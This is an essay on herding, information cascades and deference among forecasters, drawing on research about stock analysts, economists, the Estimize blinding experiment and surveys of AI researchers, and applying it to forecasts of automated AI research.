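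This stubbornness slightly hurts the individual but helps everyone who decides after her, the reverse of Banerjee's externality. AI forecasters may not be as stubborn. Laboratory subjects know their own evidence is as good as anyone else's, but someone reading a full-time forecaster's timeline usually has good reason to think her own evidence is worse.

### Why a date reveals more than a yes or no

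Carol's evidence is lost because she has to say "yes" whether she is 57% or 88% sure. If she had published her probability, Dan could have worked out what she had seen. If everyone publishes probabilities, Alice says 70% and Bob, with matching evidence, says 84%. Carol then says 93% if her evidence agrees with theirs and 70% if it doesn't.

In Ho Lee proved in 1993 that rational people whose choices reveal their beliefs this finely will converge on the truth. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) also describes Smith and Sørensen's 2000 result that yes-or-no answers can be enough if people sometimes get very strong private evidence. Someone with such evidence will go against any herd that isn't fully certain, and those who come later will understand why.

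The probabilities needn't be very precise. Suppose each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, and people round their probabilities to the nearest 10%. A cascade can't start until one side leads by five pieces of evidence, because until then a contrary piece still changes the rounded figure. The chance of a wrong cascade falls from 25% to about 1.4%.

The cascade model is hard to apply to timelines mainly because a forecaster who publishes a median date, let alone a whole distribution, reveals far more than a yes or no would. In Banerjee's formal model, people choose from a continuous range of options and still herd, but only because a near miss earns nothing. In timeline forecasting, an error of three months is clearly better than an error of ten years.

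Exact cascades are more plausible where people face coarse choices, such as whether to sign an open letter or change careers because of AI. Lee's result also depends on Dan being able to recover Carol's evidence from her number. To do that, he has to know that she had heard Alice and Bob, and how much weight she gave them. Forecasters rarely publish this.

### How people become certain of a wrong answer

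Eyster and Rabin study "naive" forecasters, who use their own evidence correctly but assume that everyone else's forecast rests only on private evidence. Each person in the line makes the mistake that Enke and Zimmermann found in most of their subjects, which is to neglect the overlap between sources. A rational diner who sees a hundred people go into restaurant A infers that about two of them had tips in its favour, while a naive diner infers that all hundred did.

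Suppose that the true answer is no, but Alice and Bob both happen to have evidence for yes. Everybody after them has evidence for no. They publish exact probabilities, and nobody knows how strong the others' evidence is, so they take each number at face value and multiply the odds together:

| Forecaster | Own evidence | Naive forecast of yes | Correct forecast of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | 70% | 70% |
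| Bob | Yes | 84% | 84% |
| Carol | No | 84% | 70% |
| Dan | No | 97% | 50% |
| Eve | No | 99.9% | 30% |

Carol counts Alice's evidence twice, once in Alice's forecast and once in Bob's. Dan counts it four times, Eve eight times, and the tenth person in line would count it 256 times. Alice's evidence always gets as much weight as everyone else's combined. The group has become almost certain of yes, even though the last three people all found evidence for no.

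Eyster and Rabin prove that naive forecasters can become fully confident of the wrong answer even when private evidence is sometimes extremely strong, which would keep rational forecasters from making this error. In their simulations of lines of forecasters whose evidence varied in strength, this happened to naive forecasters about 11% of the time. By the tenth person, 11% of the naive forecasters gave the true answer a chance of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of the rational ones.

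Rational herding can't often make people confident in a wrong answer. Anyone who starts at even odds and handles evidence correctly will be 99% sure of a wrong answer at most about 1% of the time, regardless of the network's structure or who speaks first. If a community were often certain and wrong, rational cascades could not be the reason.

New evidence doesn't necessarily correct naive forecasters' mistakes either. In another version of the model, three people take turns forever and get fresh evidence each time. They may all become certain of the wrong answer, even though any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two. This version is closer to how people forecast AI, since they repeatedly revise their timelines and read one another's revisions.

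Eyster and Rabin acknowledge that total naivety is an unrealistic simplification. Subjects in the experiments give other people's choices too little weight, but this doesn't rule out naivety, because someone can underweight others as a whole and still misjudge them relative to one another. A forecaster who gives everyone else's views a combined weight of only a third may still count the earliest view many times over within that third.

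### When everyone reads the same forecaster

Forecasters don't forecast one at a time in a fixed order. DeMarzo and colleagues modelled repeated averaging on networks, building on a rule that the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) studied when a large group that follows this rule will get the right answer.

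If attention links everybody to everybody else, at least indirectly, and opinions don't cycle forever, the group reaches a consensus. (Two people who simply adopt each other's view every round would swap opinions without end.) A person's influence is again the weight that their starting opinion has in the consensus. Write *T*ᵢⱼ for the weight that person *i* puts on person *j*'s opinion. Then the influence of *j* is

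*s*ⱼ = *s*₁*T*₁ⱼ + *s*₂*T*₂ⱼ + … + *s*ₙ*T*ₙⱼ

with all the influences adding up to 1. People are influential if influential people listen to them. Google's PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links they receive, uses a related calculation.

Suppose that Maya is a widely read forecaster and that Noor, Omar and Pia read only her. In each round, these three give half their weight to Maya's forecast and half to their own. Maya puts 70% on her own forecast and 10% on each of theirs. If her influence is *m*, then *m* = 0.7*m* + 0.5(1 − *m*), which gives *m* = 0.625. The other three have 0.125 each. Their forecasts, in years until some milestone, develop like this:

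| Round | Maya | Noor | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Eventually | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The starting forecasts averaged 8.25 years. After three rounds, forecasts that were up to nine years apart are within about six months of one another, and their average has moved about halfway to Maya's starting forecast. If the four starting views were independent and equally accurate, the consensus is as precise as the average of about 2.3 such views.

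If Maya had a thousand readers with the same habits and spread the same 30% of her attention over all of them, her influence would still be 0.625. However many people joined, the consensus could never be more accurate than the average of about 2.6 independent forecasters (1/0.625²). Golub and Jackson's main result generalises this: as a group grows, its consensus converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Otherwise that person's private error keeps a fixed weight and never averages out.

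A small group of prominent people, like a single prominent person, can keep the consensus from converging on the truth. This happens if everyone gives the group some minimum share of attention, either directly or by reading others who read it, and the group doesn't grow along with the network. Where attention is always mutual and people weight all their contacts equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts, and the consensus fails to converge on the truth only if someone keeps a substantial share of all the links as the network grows.

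A group that fails this test can still forecast quite well. If Maya's readers gave her 10% of their weight instead of half, her influence would drop to 0.25. It still wouldn't shrink as the group grew, but the ceiling would rise from 2.6 independent forecasters to 16. Maya may also deserve her influence. A weight of 0.625 in the group of four is right if her typical error is about 45% as large as each of the others', and people tend to read forecasters they have reason to trust. Golub and Jackson found no connection between how fast a group converges and whether it converges on the truth, so the speed of agreement doesn't help to tell a good consensus from a bad one.

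The model assumes that everyone starts with a view based on one piece of evidence, receives no more evidence, and never changes whom they trust. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that everyone starts with a view. That assumption fits AI timelines poorly, because many people with an opinion on them probably had none until they read someone else's. In the 2019 model, the weight of an informed person's evidence depends on how much of the network is closer to that person than to any other informed person. Even a network that would pass Golub and Jackson's test can settle on a consensus that reflects only a fraction of its members' evidence.

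## Do professional forecasters copy one another?

We can use theory to work out how copying would affect a group's forecasts, but not how much copying happens. Stock analysts and economists are good groups to study because they publish thousands of numerical forecasts of company earnings, economic growth and exchange rates, can usually see one another's forecasts, and often learn the true figures within months.

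### Why forecasters might not publish their best guess

The people in the cascade models want only to be right, but professional forecasters also want to look good. Scharfstein and Stein showed in 1990 how this desire can lead to herding. In their model, good forecasters tend to receive the same informative signals while bad ones receive only noise, so two forecasters who agree look more able than two who disagree. A forecaster who follows a colleague and turns out wrong can blame bad luck that misled them both, and so looks less bad than one who is wrong alone.

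Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, review a subtler theory that two of them had developed earlier. Suppose the public view is that a milestone is 10 years away, and Rosa's private evidence points to 4 years. If she trusts both equally, her honest forecast is 7. Readers who expect honesty can infer from this that her evidence pointed to 4. But Rosa expects the true answer to be about 7, which would make her evidence look three years off. If she publishes 8.5 instead, readers will infer that her evidence pointed to 7, so she can seem better informed than she is by moving towards the public view.

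This stops working once readers catch on. In equilibrium, Rosa can credibly tell them whether her evidence points to an earlier or a later date than the public view, but not by how much. Her forecast is then vague rather than biased. This matters for cascades because readers now learn little more than the direction of her evidence from a date that would otherwise have revealed nearly everything she knew.

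Other rewards encourage forecasters to differ from one another. A forecaster who is alone in predicting a surprise gets far more attention than one who was right along with everyone else. Suppose everyone who names the right year shares a prize equally. Rosa gives 2029 a 40% chance and 2032 a 20% chance, but she expects nine other people to name 2029 and only one to name 2032. If she names 2029, she has a 40% chance of a tenth of the prize, worth 4% of it on average. If she names 2032, she has a 20% chance of half the prize, worth 10% on average. So she names 2032, even though she thinks it is half as likely. Marinovic and colleagues show that forecasters who care about both reputation and winning publish their honest view only if the two motives balance exactly.

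Employers seem to punish beginners for bold forecasts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, even after allowing for accuracy, over forecasts far from the consensus. Beginners accordingly stayed closer to the consensus. Marcelino (2015), in *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts’ Employment Outcome?*, a master's dissertation, found a similar but weaker pattern in US data from 1983 to 2013, and it faded after 2003. Marcelino assumed that analysts had lost their jobs if their forecasts disappeared from a database, so some may have left by choice.

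*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) finds that analysts with more experience and better past accuracy are more likely to make bold forecasts. But boldness isn't a reliable sign of skill, since *Dynamic Forecasting Behavior by Analysts* reports that both the best and the worst performers make bolder forecasts than those in the middle. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang studied competition for star rankings and for standing within firms between 1991 and 2007. They found that analysts who were behind partway through the year were more likely than the leaders to become bolder, perhaps because they had less to lose.

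### A test that separates herding from shared evidence

Forecasters whose predictions move closer together may be copying one another, or they may be reacting to the same news. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt tested whether forecasters of nine currencies revised their forecasts towards the consensus. Their data ran up to December 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters for most currencies. When they compared each revision with the current consensus, 86% of cases looked like herding. When they used the previous consensus, which forecasters had had time to see, the figure fell to 44%. Much of the apparent herding may therefore have been a common response to that month's news.

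*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) avoids this problem by comparing forecasts with actual earnings. Suppose analysts on average expect a company to earn $5 a share, and Rosa forecasts $7. If $7 is her honest best guess, actual earnings are as likely to be above it as below it. If she really expects $9 and has moved towards the others, actual earnings will usually be above $7. If she really expects $6 and has moved away from them, actual earnings will usually be below $7. The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts below the consensus.

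The test therefore averages two shares, the share of forecasts above the consensus that turned out too high and the share of forecasts below the consensus that turned out too low. This average, called *S*, should be 50% if forecasters are honest, lower if they herd and higher if they exaggerate.

Shared evidence doesn't distort *S*. If twenty analysts read the same report and honestly arrive at the same figure, that figure is as likely to be too high as too low, so their agreement doesn't count as herding. Shocks that affect everyone don't distort *S* either. In a year when profits collapse, perhaps 80% of the forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and 20% of those below it turn out too low, but the average of the two rates is still 50%.

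However, the test detects only people who publish something other than what they believe. If an analyst's honest best guess already draws on her colleagues' forecasts and gives them the weight they deserve, *S* stays at 50%. Deference like Kokotajlo's to Lifland and Greenblatt could easily go undetected. A score of 50% would therefore mean that forecasters published what they believed, even if they had relied on one another's forecasts to form those beliefs.

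Bernhardt and colleagues found that US stock analysts do the opposite of herding, issuing earnings forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) repeated the test on German forecasts from 1994 to 2005 and found an *S* of about 60%. Exaggeration was stronger for companies that more analysts followed, as the contest theory would suggest. It also appeared in forecasts for the young companies on Germany's Neuer Markt during the dot-com bubble, when many people thought analysts were simply following one another.

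Economists show a similar pattern. *Do US Macroeconomics Forecasters Exaggerate Their Differences?* (Clements, 2014) found that forecasters of US growth and inflation tend to exaggerate their differences, except at the shortest horizon, where they tend to herd. In Allayioti and Garratt's currency data, *S* also indicated exaggeration more often than herding, especially at longer horizons, though the longest was only a year.

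This exaggeration may not be deliberate. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters typically over-react to their own news. A forecaster who sincerely overrates her evidence would get the same *S* as one who exaggerates to win attention.

Analysts do seem to herd when they tell investors whether to buy or sell a stock. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, reasoned that if investors know this, they will react more strongly when an analyst moves away from the consensus than when she moves towards it, and found that share prices did react this way. The evidence is indirect, because recommendations that move away from the consensus may simply contain more news. Still, it fits the idea that people herd more easily when they choose from a few options than when they publish a number.

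### What happens when forecasters can't see one another's numbers

Estimize is a website where professionals, students and others forecast company earnings. Until 2015, users could see the site's average forecast and one another's forecasts before entering their own. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied 38,115 forecasts for 2,147 earnings announcements, and could see from the site's records who had first looked at other users' forecasts or the average.

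Users who had looked at others' forecasts made slightly better forecasts themselves, with errors up to 0.7 cents a share smaller. But when Da and Huang averaged each group's forecasts for each announcement, the average from users who hadn't looked was more accurate 59% of the time. Page's identity explains how this can happen. The forecasts of users who had looked were also less varied, and the loss of variety outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

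People who look at others' forecasts might also have less information of their own to begin with. To rule this out, Da and Huang worked with Estimize to hide the other forecasts from randomly chosen users, for randomly chosen companies. They matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see the other forecasts. The blind forecasts were again slightly worse individually, but their average was more accurate for 62 of 103 announcements. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001, which looks like a mistake. A simple binomial test gives about 0.02, which is still reasonable evidence that the blind average was better.

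In a pilot covering 13 announcements, users could revise their blind forecasts after seeing other people's. The average blind forecast was more accurate than the average revised one for ten announcements, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Many of the margins were tiny, though. For Apple, the blind average missed by 7.44 cents a share and the revised average by 7.45 cents. In November 2015, Estimize nevertheless began hiding other people's forecasts from all users until they had entered their own. Its average forecast was more accurate than Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiments and 64% of the time in the year after the switch, although other changes could have contributed.

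The experiment hid other Estimize users' opinions from blind users but left most of the shared public information in place, including past earnings and Wall Street's average forecast. This makes it much better evidence about copying than a comparison between people who happen to agree and people who don't.

These results are compatible with those of Bernhardt and colleagues, because Da and Huang count any weight given to others' forecasts as herding, even when that weight is warranted. Their estimates imply that users exaggerated on average, whether or not they had looked at others' forecasts. Those who hadn't looked gave their own information about 1.7 times the weight that would have made their individual forecasts most accurate, and those who had looked gave it about 1.2 times that weight.

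A group's average can benefit from exaggeration. Suppose twenty forecasters know the same public estimate of a date, and each also has a private estimate. The errors in all twenty-one estimates are independent and typically four years. Each forecaster makes her own forecast as accurate as possible by giving equal weight to the public estimate and her private one. But then every forecast includes half of the public estimate's error, and averaging doesn't remove it.

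| Weight on own estimate | Typical error of one forecaster | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (herding) | 3.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 50% (honest) | 2.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 75% (exaggerating) | 3.2 years | 1.2 years |

Herding and exaggerating reduce an individual's accuracy equally, but they have opposite effects on the average forecast. The calculation also helps explain another result from Bordalo and colleagues, that the average forecast under-reacts to news even though individuals over-react. Even if every forecaster gives her own estimate a weight of 75%, the public estimate still has a weight of 25% in the average, when it should have only 1/21, or about 5%.

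Da and Huang also found that users relied more on the crowd when it included influential people. They measured influence by applying PageRank to records of who viewed whose forecasts. Users' past accuracy did not predict their influence. When influential users forecast above the consensus even though the company's share price was falling, the final average tended to become less accurate. Later users repeated the influential users' errors in the forecasts they added to the average, as the readers of Maya's forecasts did in the earlier example.

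### Errors that whole professions shared

Forecasters can also make the same mistake without anyone deliberately altering a forecast. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth from 1992 to 2014. The average private-sector forecast made in April of the year before a recession pointed to only 5 of the 153 recessions. Economists lowered their forecasts as the recessions approached but badly underestimated the damage until the recession year was almost over. Government and international bodies published nearly the same forecasts as private economists and missed the recessions just as often.

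That similarity doesn't prove copying, because all these economists watch the same statistics. The count of 5 in 153 is also weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems, because if a recession has a 15% chance, the best single forecast of growth will usually still be positive. The slow revisions are better evidence of a fault. Forecasters missed strong booms too, so the problem wasn't just optimism. We would expect slow revisions if each economist had a little of the news and the average forecast gave too much weight to what everyone already believed.

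Physicists have also made shared errors and been too sure of their results. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared older measurements of quantities such as the speed of light with later, more precise values. The later values fell outside the published error ranges much too often. For example, Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence in 1941 and recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 16 higher, four times the error he allowed. Several measurements from the previous decade had agreed closely with his figure.

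Experimental results may drift towards the accepted value because experimenters look hard for mistakes when a result surprises them, but stop looking once it matches that value. This can happen even if every correction is honest. Similar equipment could also produce similar errors without this selective checking. Someone who builds a model of AI progress could introduce the same bias by rechecking the assumptions only when the model gives a surprising date.

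### What carries over to AI timelines

Nobody can run Bernhardt and colleagues' test on forecasts of automated AI research, and the arrival of one milestone wouldn't change that. Suppose some people predict dates earlier than the consensus and others predict later ones. If the milestone arrives before the consensus date, every date after the consensus was too late, so one of the two shares in *S* is 100% and their average is at least 50%. The same is true if the milestone arrives after the consensus date. A single event therefore can't show herding on this test, however much the forecasters copied one another. Forecasts of benchmark scores and company revenues resolve often enough to test, but people may be more candid about next year's benchmark than about a milestone that could define their careers.

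Financial forecasters also get quick feedback. An analyst who doubts the consensus can be proved right by the end of the quarter, whereas someone who predicts full automation in 2040 may wait many years for credit. Until then, editors, employers and colleagues have to judge her by her arguments and by whether her date seems sensible to them, which could reward forecasters who agree with them. But the great uncertainty about AI may reduce the temptation to distort forecasts. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test of the reputation theory by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported their information more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain.

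The benefit of hiding other people's forecasts depends on whether forecasters have evidence of their own. An Estimize user might have some from working in a company's industry or shopping in its stores. Someone whose whole view of AI timelines comes from two well-known forecasters would have little to contribute by forecasting without seeing other people's answers. For people who do have their own evidence, reading others' forecasts will probably improve their individual forecasts but may make the group's average worse. They could avoid this tradeoff by publishing their independent impressions alongside their all-things-considered forecasts.

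AI forecasters have incentives both to be bold and to conform, and the two can reinforce each other. Stock analysts have one obvious consensus to approach or avoid, but AI forecasters have several. A forecast of full automation by 2028 might be bold among economists but ordinary among the forecaster's own colleagues. It could win her public attention for standing out and her colleagues' approval for fitting in. Both incentives would then push her towards her cluster's view, and a test that measured only her distance from the general consensus would misclassify her conformity as independence.

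## Do forecasts of automated AI research follow the forecaster's circle?

Da and Huang could see from a website's records who had looked at other people's forecasts. Nobody has such records for AI timelines, so the most direct evidence of copying is what people say when asked whose judgement they rely on.

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people often debate AI timelines, answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The two most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because they thought the three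 relied on similar assumptions or arguments. If a respondent named Cotra first and Karnofsky second, those two opinions may therefore have been less independent than they seemed.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest, and it covered only 91 volunteers. People with their own views may have been more likely to answer, and respondents may have been more willing to claim such views because the forums admire independent thinking. The organisers didn't ask how much weight people gave to each name. The line between deferring to someone and forming your own view is also unclear, since a person who spends half an hour putting new numbers into Cotra's model could reasonably name either Cotra or themselves.

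Clarke (2022) invited people to take the survey in a post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, and suspected there that everything the community knew about timelines came from about ten people. If so, people who treated one another's forecasts as independent would think the question more settled than it was. The figure of ten was a guess, and the survey couldn't confirm it because the people respondents named may have had sources of their own.

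One reader of the post thought that people often believe a technical argument has persuaded them when they are really trusting whoever made it. Another described "anti-deference", in which a community dismisses outsiders such as the AI critic Gary Marcus, or even becomes more confident when they disagree with it. Its members could then share an error without copying anyone, because they would all be ignoring the same objections.

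A third reader remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI would soon pass some threshold. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. AI did pass the threshold about a year later. This is weak evidence because the reader couldn't remember what the threshold was, but it illustrates how a forecast repeated by a dozen people can come from one person and still be correct.

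### Which way does deference push?

Clarke worried about false confidence in general, while Kokotajlo has argued in a forum discussion that information cascades made people's timelines too long. As evidence, he cited a poll in one of his posts, where respondents' independent impressions gave notably shorter timelines than their all-things-considered forecasts. He also thought people who expected AI soon often kept quiet, partly because the public found their views strange and partly because they thought spreading the arguments might be dangerous. He called both pieces of evidence weak, and readers of his posts are not a random sample.

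Still, other cases point the same way. Kokotajlo's deference to Lifland and Greenblatt made his August 2026 estimate later by about half a year. Another forecaster on the forums reports that considering other people's views makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later, though it also raises his probability of very short timelines. Deference seems to make unusually early forecasts later. It could easily make a newcomer's forecast earlier if they would have guessed 2060 without reading Kokotajlo.

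In the same discussion, Kokotajlo said that the people whose views he respected had medians between 2 and 40 years away. His opponent replied that treating such a range as the accepted one, without evidence that others could check, could itself start a cascade. This objection has some merit, because if a forecaster's date affects whether people consider her reasonable, the forecasters considered reasonable will agree more than the evidence warrants.

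Forum users debated the question again in 2026. One argued that superforecasters' opinions on AI should hardly change anyone's mind, because they had forecast AI progress badly and mostly didn't know the technical arguments. He also wanted people to publish their own views without deferring to others, because the group would learn more even if each person was less accurate. The Estimize experiments found much the same tradeoff. A critic replied that "domain expert" often just means someone with strong opinions about a complicated subject, and that several fairly independent signals are probably better than one expert's reasoning. The critic also doubted that thinking for oneself avoids groupthink, because a community influences which counterarguments its members look for.

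Another user half-seriously considered rolling a die to decide which forecaster to believe, but gave this up after realising that nobody works out AI timelines from scratch and that choosing whom to trust already takes some understanding of the subject. This seems right, and it limits what any survey of deference can show, because most people's timelines are partly their own and partly borrowed. Some forecasters also try to leave deference out of their published numbers, while the AI Futures Project leaves it in, so two dates from the same circle may reflect very different amounts of deference.

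### Company researchers and academics

If forecasters' social circles shape their predictions, people at different institutions should see the same question differently. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to overcome. Participants also said their colleagues tended to share their views.

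The split wasn't complete. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a company researcher objected to the idea that automation would arrive all at once. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so the two groups disagreed less about its importance than about how hard it would be.

Participants offered several explanations for the split:

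- *Evidence.* Company staff had seen the latest systems and had watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. One said that this first-hand experience was a large part of the difference.
- *Selection.* Some thought that people who already believed in rapid progress were more likely to leave academia for the companies.
- *Money.* Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have reason to exaggerate. A company researcher thought that academics, for their part, feared losing funding if they discussed such scenarios.
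- *Norms.* Academics described a culture in which criticism is a sign of competence and talk of an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Company staff said that their leaders encouraged such talk.

Only the first of these is a good reason to trust the companies' view more. It has gained some support since the interviews, because AI now completes a substantial share of the research and development at Anthropic with only high-level supervision. But a group selected for its optimism would also have been right about this, so we can't infer from the events of 2026 why company staff agreed with one another in 2025.

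The four people who had left the companies had seen inside evidence but no longer had the same employer or colleagues. Their views were mixed, which would fit if doubters are more likely to leave, if a company's social pressure wears off, or if people's evidence goes out of date after they leave. Four people are too few to choose between these explanations. Recording researchers' views before they join a company and again a year or two later would be more informative, because it would separate selection from what happens afterwards. Money and reputation could affect what people say without changing what they believe, but the interviews were anonymous, so this is unlikely to explain the whole split.

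The way Field and colleagues recruited participants may also have skewed their sample. They invited 182 people, and only about 14% agreed to talk. Researchers who think the topic is silly were probably less likely to accept. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal networks, including contacts from MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. This could make the participants more alike than AI researchers in general, although the interviewers asked for introductions to people who might disagree.

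A more serious problem is that the AI model Claude sorted the participants' views into categories for the paper's charts, and the example prompt in the appendix includes each participant's type of organisation. If the prompts for the other charts did the same, Claude's learned associations about companies and academics could have influenced how it classified unclear answers, which would exaggerate the split. The first author developed the themes alone, and nobody else checked them. The remarks about like-minded colleagues are also second-hand, and people often overestimate how many others share their opinions.

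In a small pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. They defined this as a two-year period with as large a relative increase in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. The median forecast was 20% among the AI forecasters and 8% among the superforecasters.

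When both groups then assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the AI forecasters' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. The gap nearly vanished under this shared assumption, which suggests that the groups had differed mainly in what they expected AI to be able to do, rather than in how much they thought automation would speed up progress.

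When participants instead assumed that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI forecasters thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So the two groups may also disagree about how far to trust an expert consensus. With only eighteen participants, one or two people could have moved any of these medians.

### A panel in which profession hardly matters

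The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger. The Forecasting Research Institute began surveying it monthly in June 2025 and plans to continue for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. It compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters and the public. The experts explain their reasoning in writing, and most of the questions will have answers that can be checked.

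Across the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four professions. Economists, often assumed to be sceptics, did not stand out as a group. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 20. The excess of 12 is hard to interpret because the same people's answers appear in several comparisons, but the differences were small in any case.

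This fits badly with the simple view that people's professional surroundings determine their forecasts. But it doesn't refute Field and colleagues, because LEAP's categories differ from theirs. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia), so the industry median could hide a distinctive view among them. The panel's computer scientists also include some researchers who work outside universities. And most questions in the first three surveys were about topics such as electricity use, drug discovery and AI companions, on which company staff may have no special view.

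Profession is also a poor proxy for a forecaster's social circle. An economist and a programmer who read the same forum every day may share more sources than two economists who have never met. The institute plans to look for "schools of thought" by grouping panellists who give similar answers across many questions. This would reveal circles that cut across professions, though similar answers could still come from similar evidence.

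The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was slightly earlier, at 2047.

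The experts' median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence is conditional on its arrival before 2100, which they give a median probability of 80%. Someone who held exactly the median views would therefore give it a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s.

These dates are also for a different milestone from automated AI research. It requires a commercially available system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A company could automate all its own research years before an AI system was that good at law, teaching and accounting. It could also keep the system to itself, as many of Field and colleagues' participants expected, and then the system wouldn't count, however capable it was. The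 gap between LEAP's 2050 and the AI Futures Project's much earlier dates therefore partly reflects different milestones, so we can't treat it as a measure of one circle's bias.

LEAP also shows that convergence is hard to interpret. In its first survey and again nine months later, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters may have deferred to the experts, whose earlier answers the institute had published, or both groups may have responded independently to how much AI had improved in those nine months.

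In LEAP's survey on AI research and development, which ran in November and December 2025, experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar numbers. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes deep disagreements in their written reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise revenues enormously without more hiring. If the forecasters had simply absorbed one another's arguments, they would probably have given more similar reasons.

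LEAP's panellists may have started from the same number, because the organisers give them background figures. A mistake in one of these could affect everybody. When the organisers asked what share of American working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, they showed researchers' current estimate of 2%. The researchers later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If panellists reasoned in multiples of the current level, the old figure would have made all their forecasts too low by about half, even if no two of them had ever met.

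### Shared data and borrowed models

Forecasters of automated AI research also share a lot of data, much of it from METR. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates when an Automated Coder will arrive largely by extrapolating METR's "time horizons", which measure how long the software tasks that AI models can complete would take a human. The project explains that it doesn't simply trust experts, because they disagree and mostly haven't thought much about the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The project therefore defers less to the wider profession than many people would, but it depends heavily on METR's measurements.

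Many others use the same measurements. Cotra, whom forum users deferred to most in 2022, explains on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that she states her software forecasts in time horizons. Several of Field and colleagues' participants mentioned time horizons when asked what would change their minds, and one company researcher was using the trend for their own planning. LEAP's panellists also forecast time horizons in spring 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028.

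Any flaw in METR's measurements could therefore affect forecasters at METR, at AI companies and on expert panels at once. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he was "quite nervous" about relying on the trend so much. METR had apparently used more skilled people to time the longer tasks, he noted, and its method of fitting a curve to the results can lower a model's score when the model improves on some tasks. He guessed that neither problem made a big difference. He also feared that METR would stop measuring time horizons by 2027 because longer tasks cost so much more to build and time.

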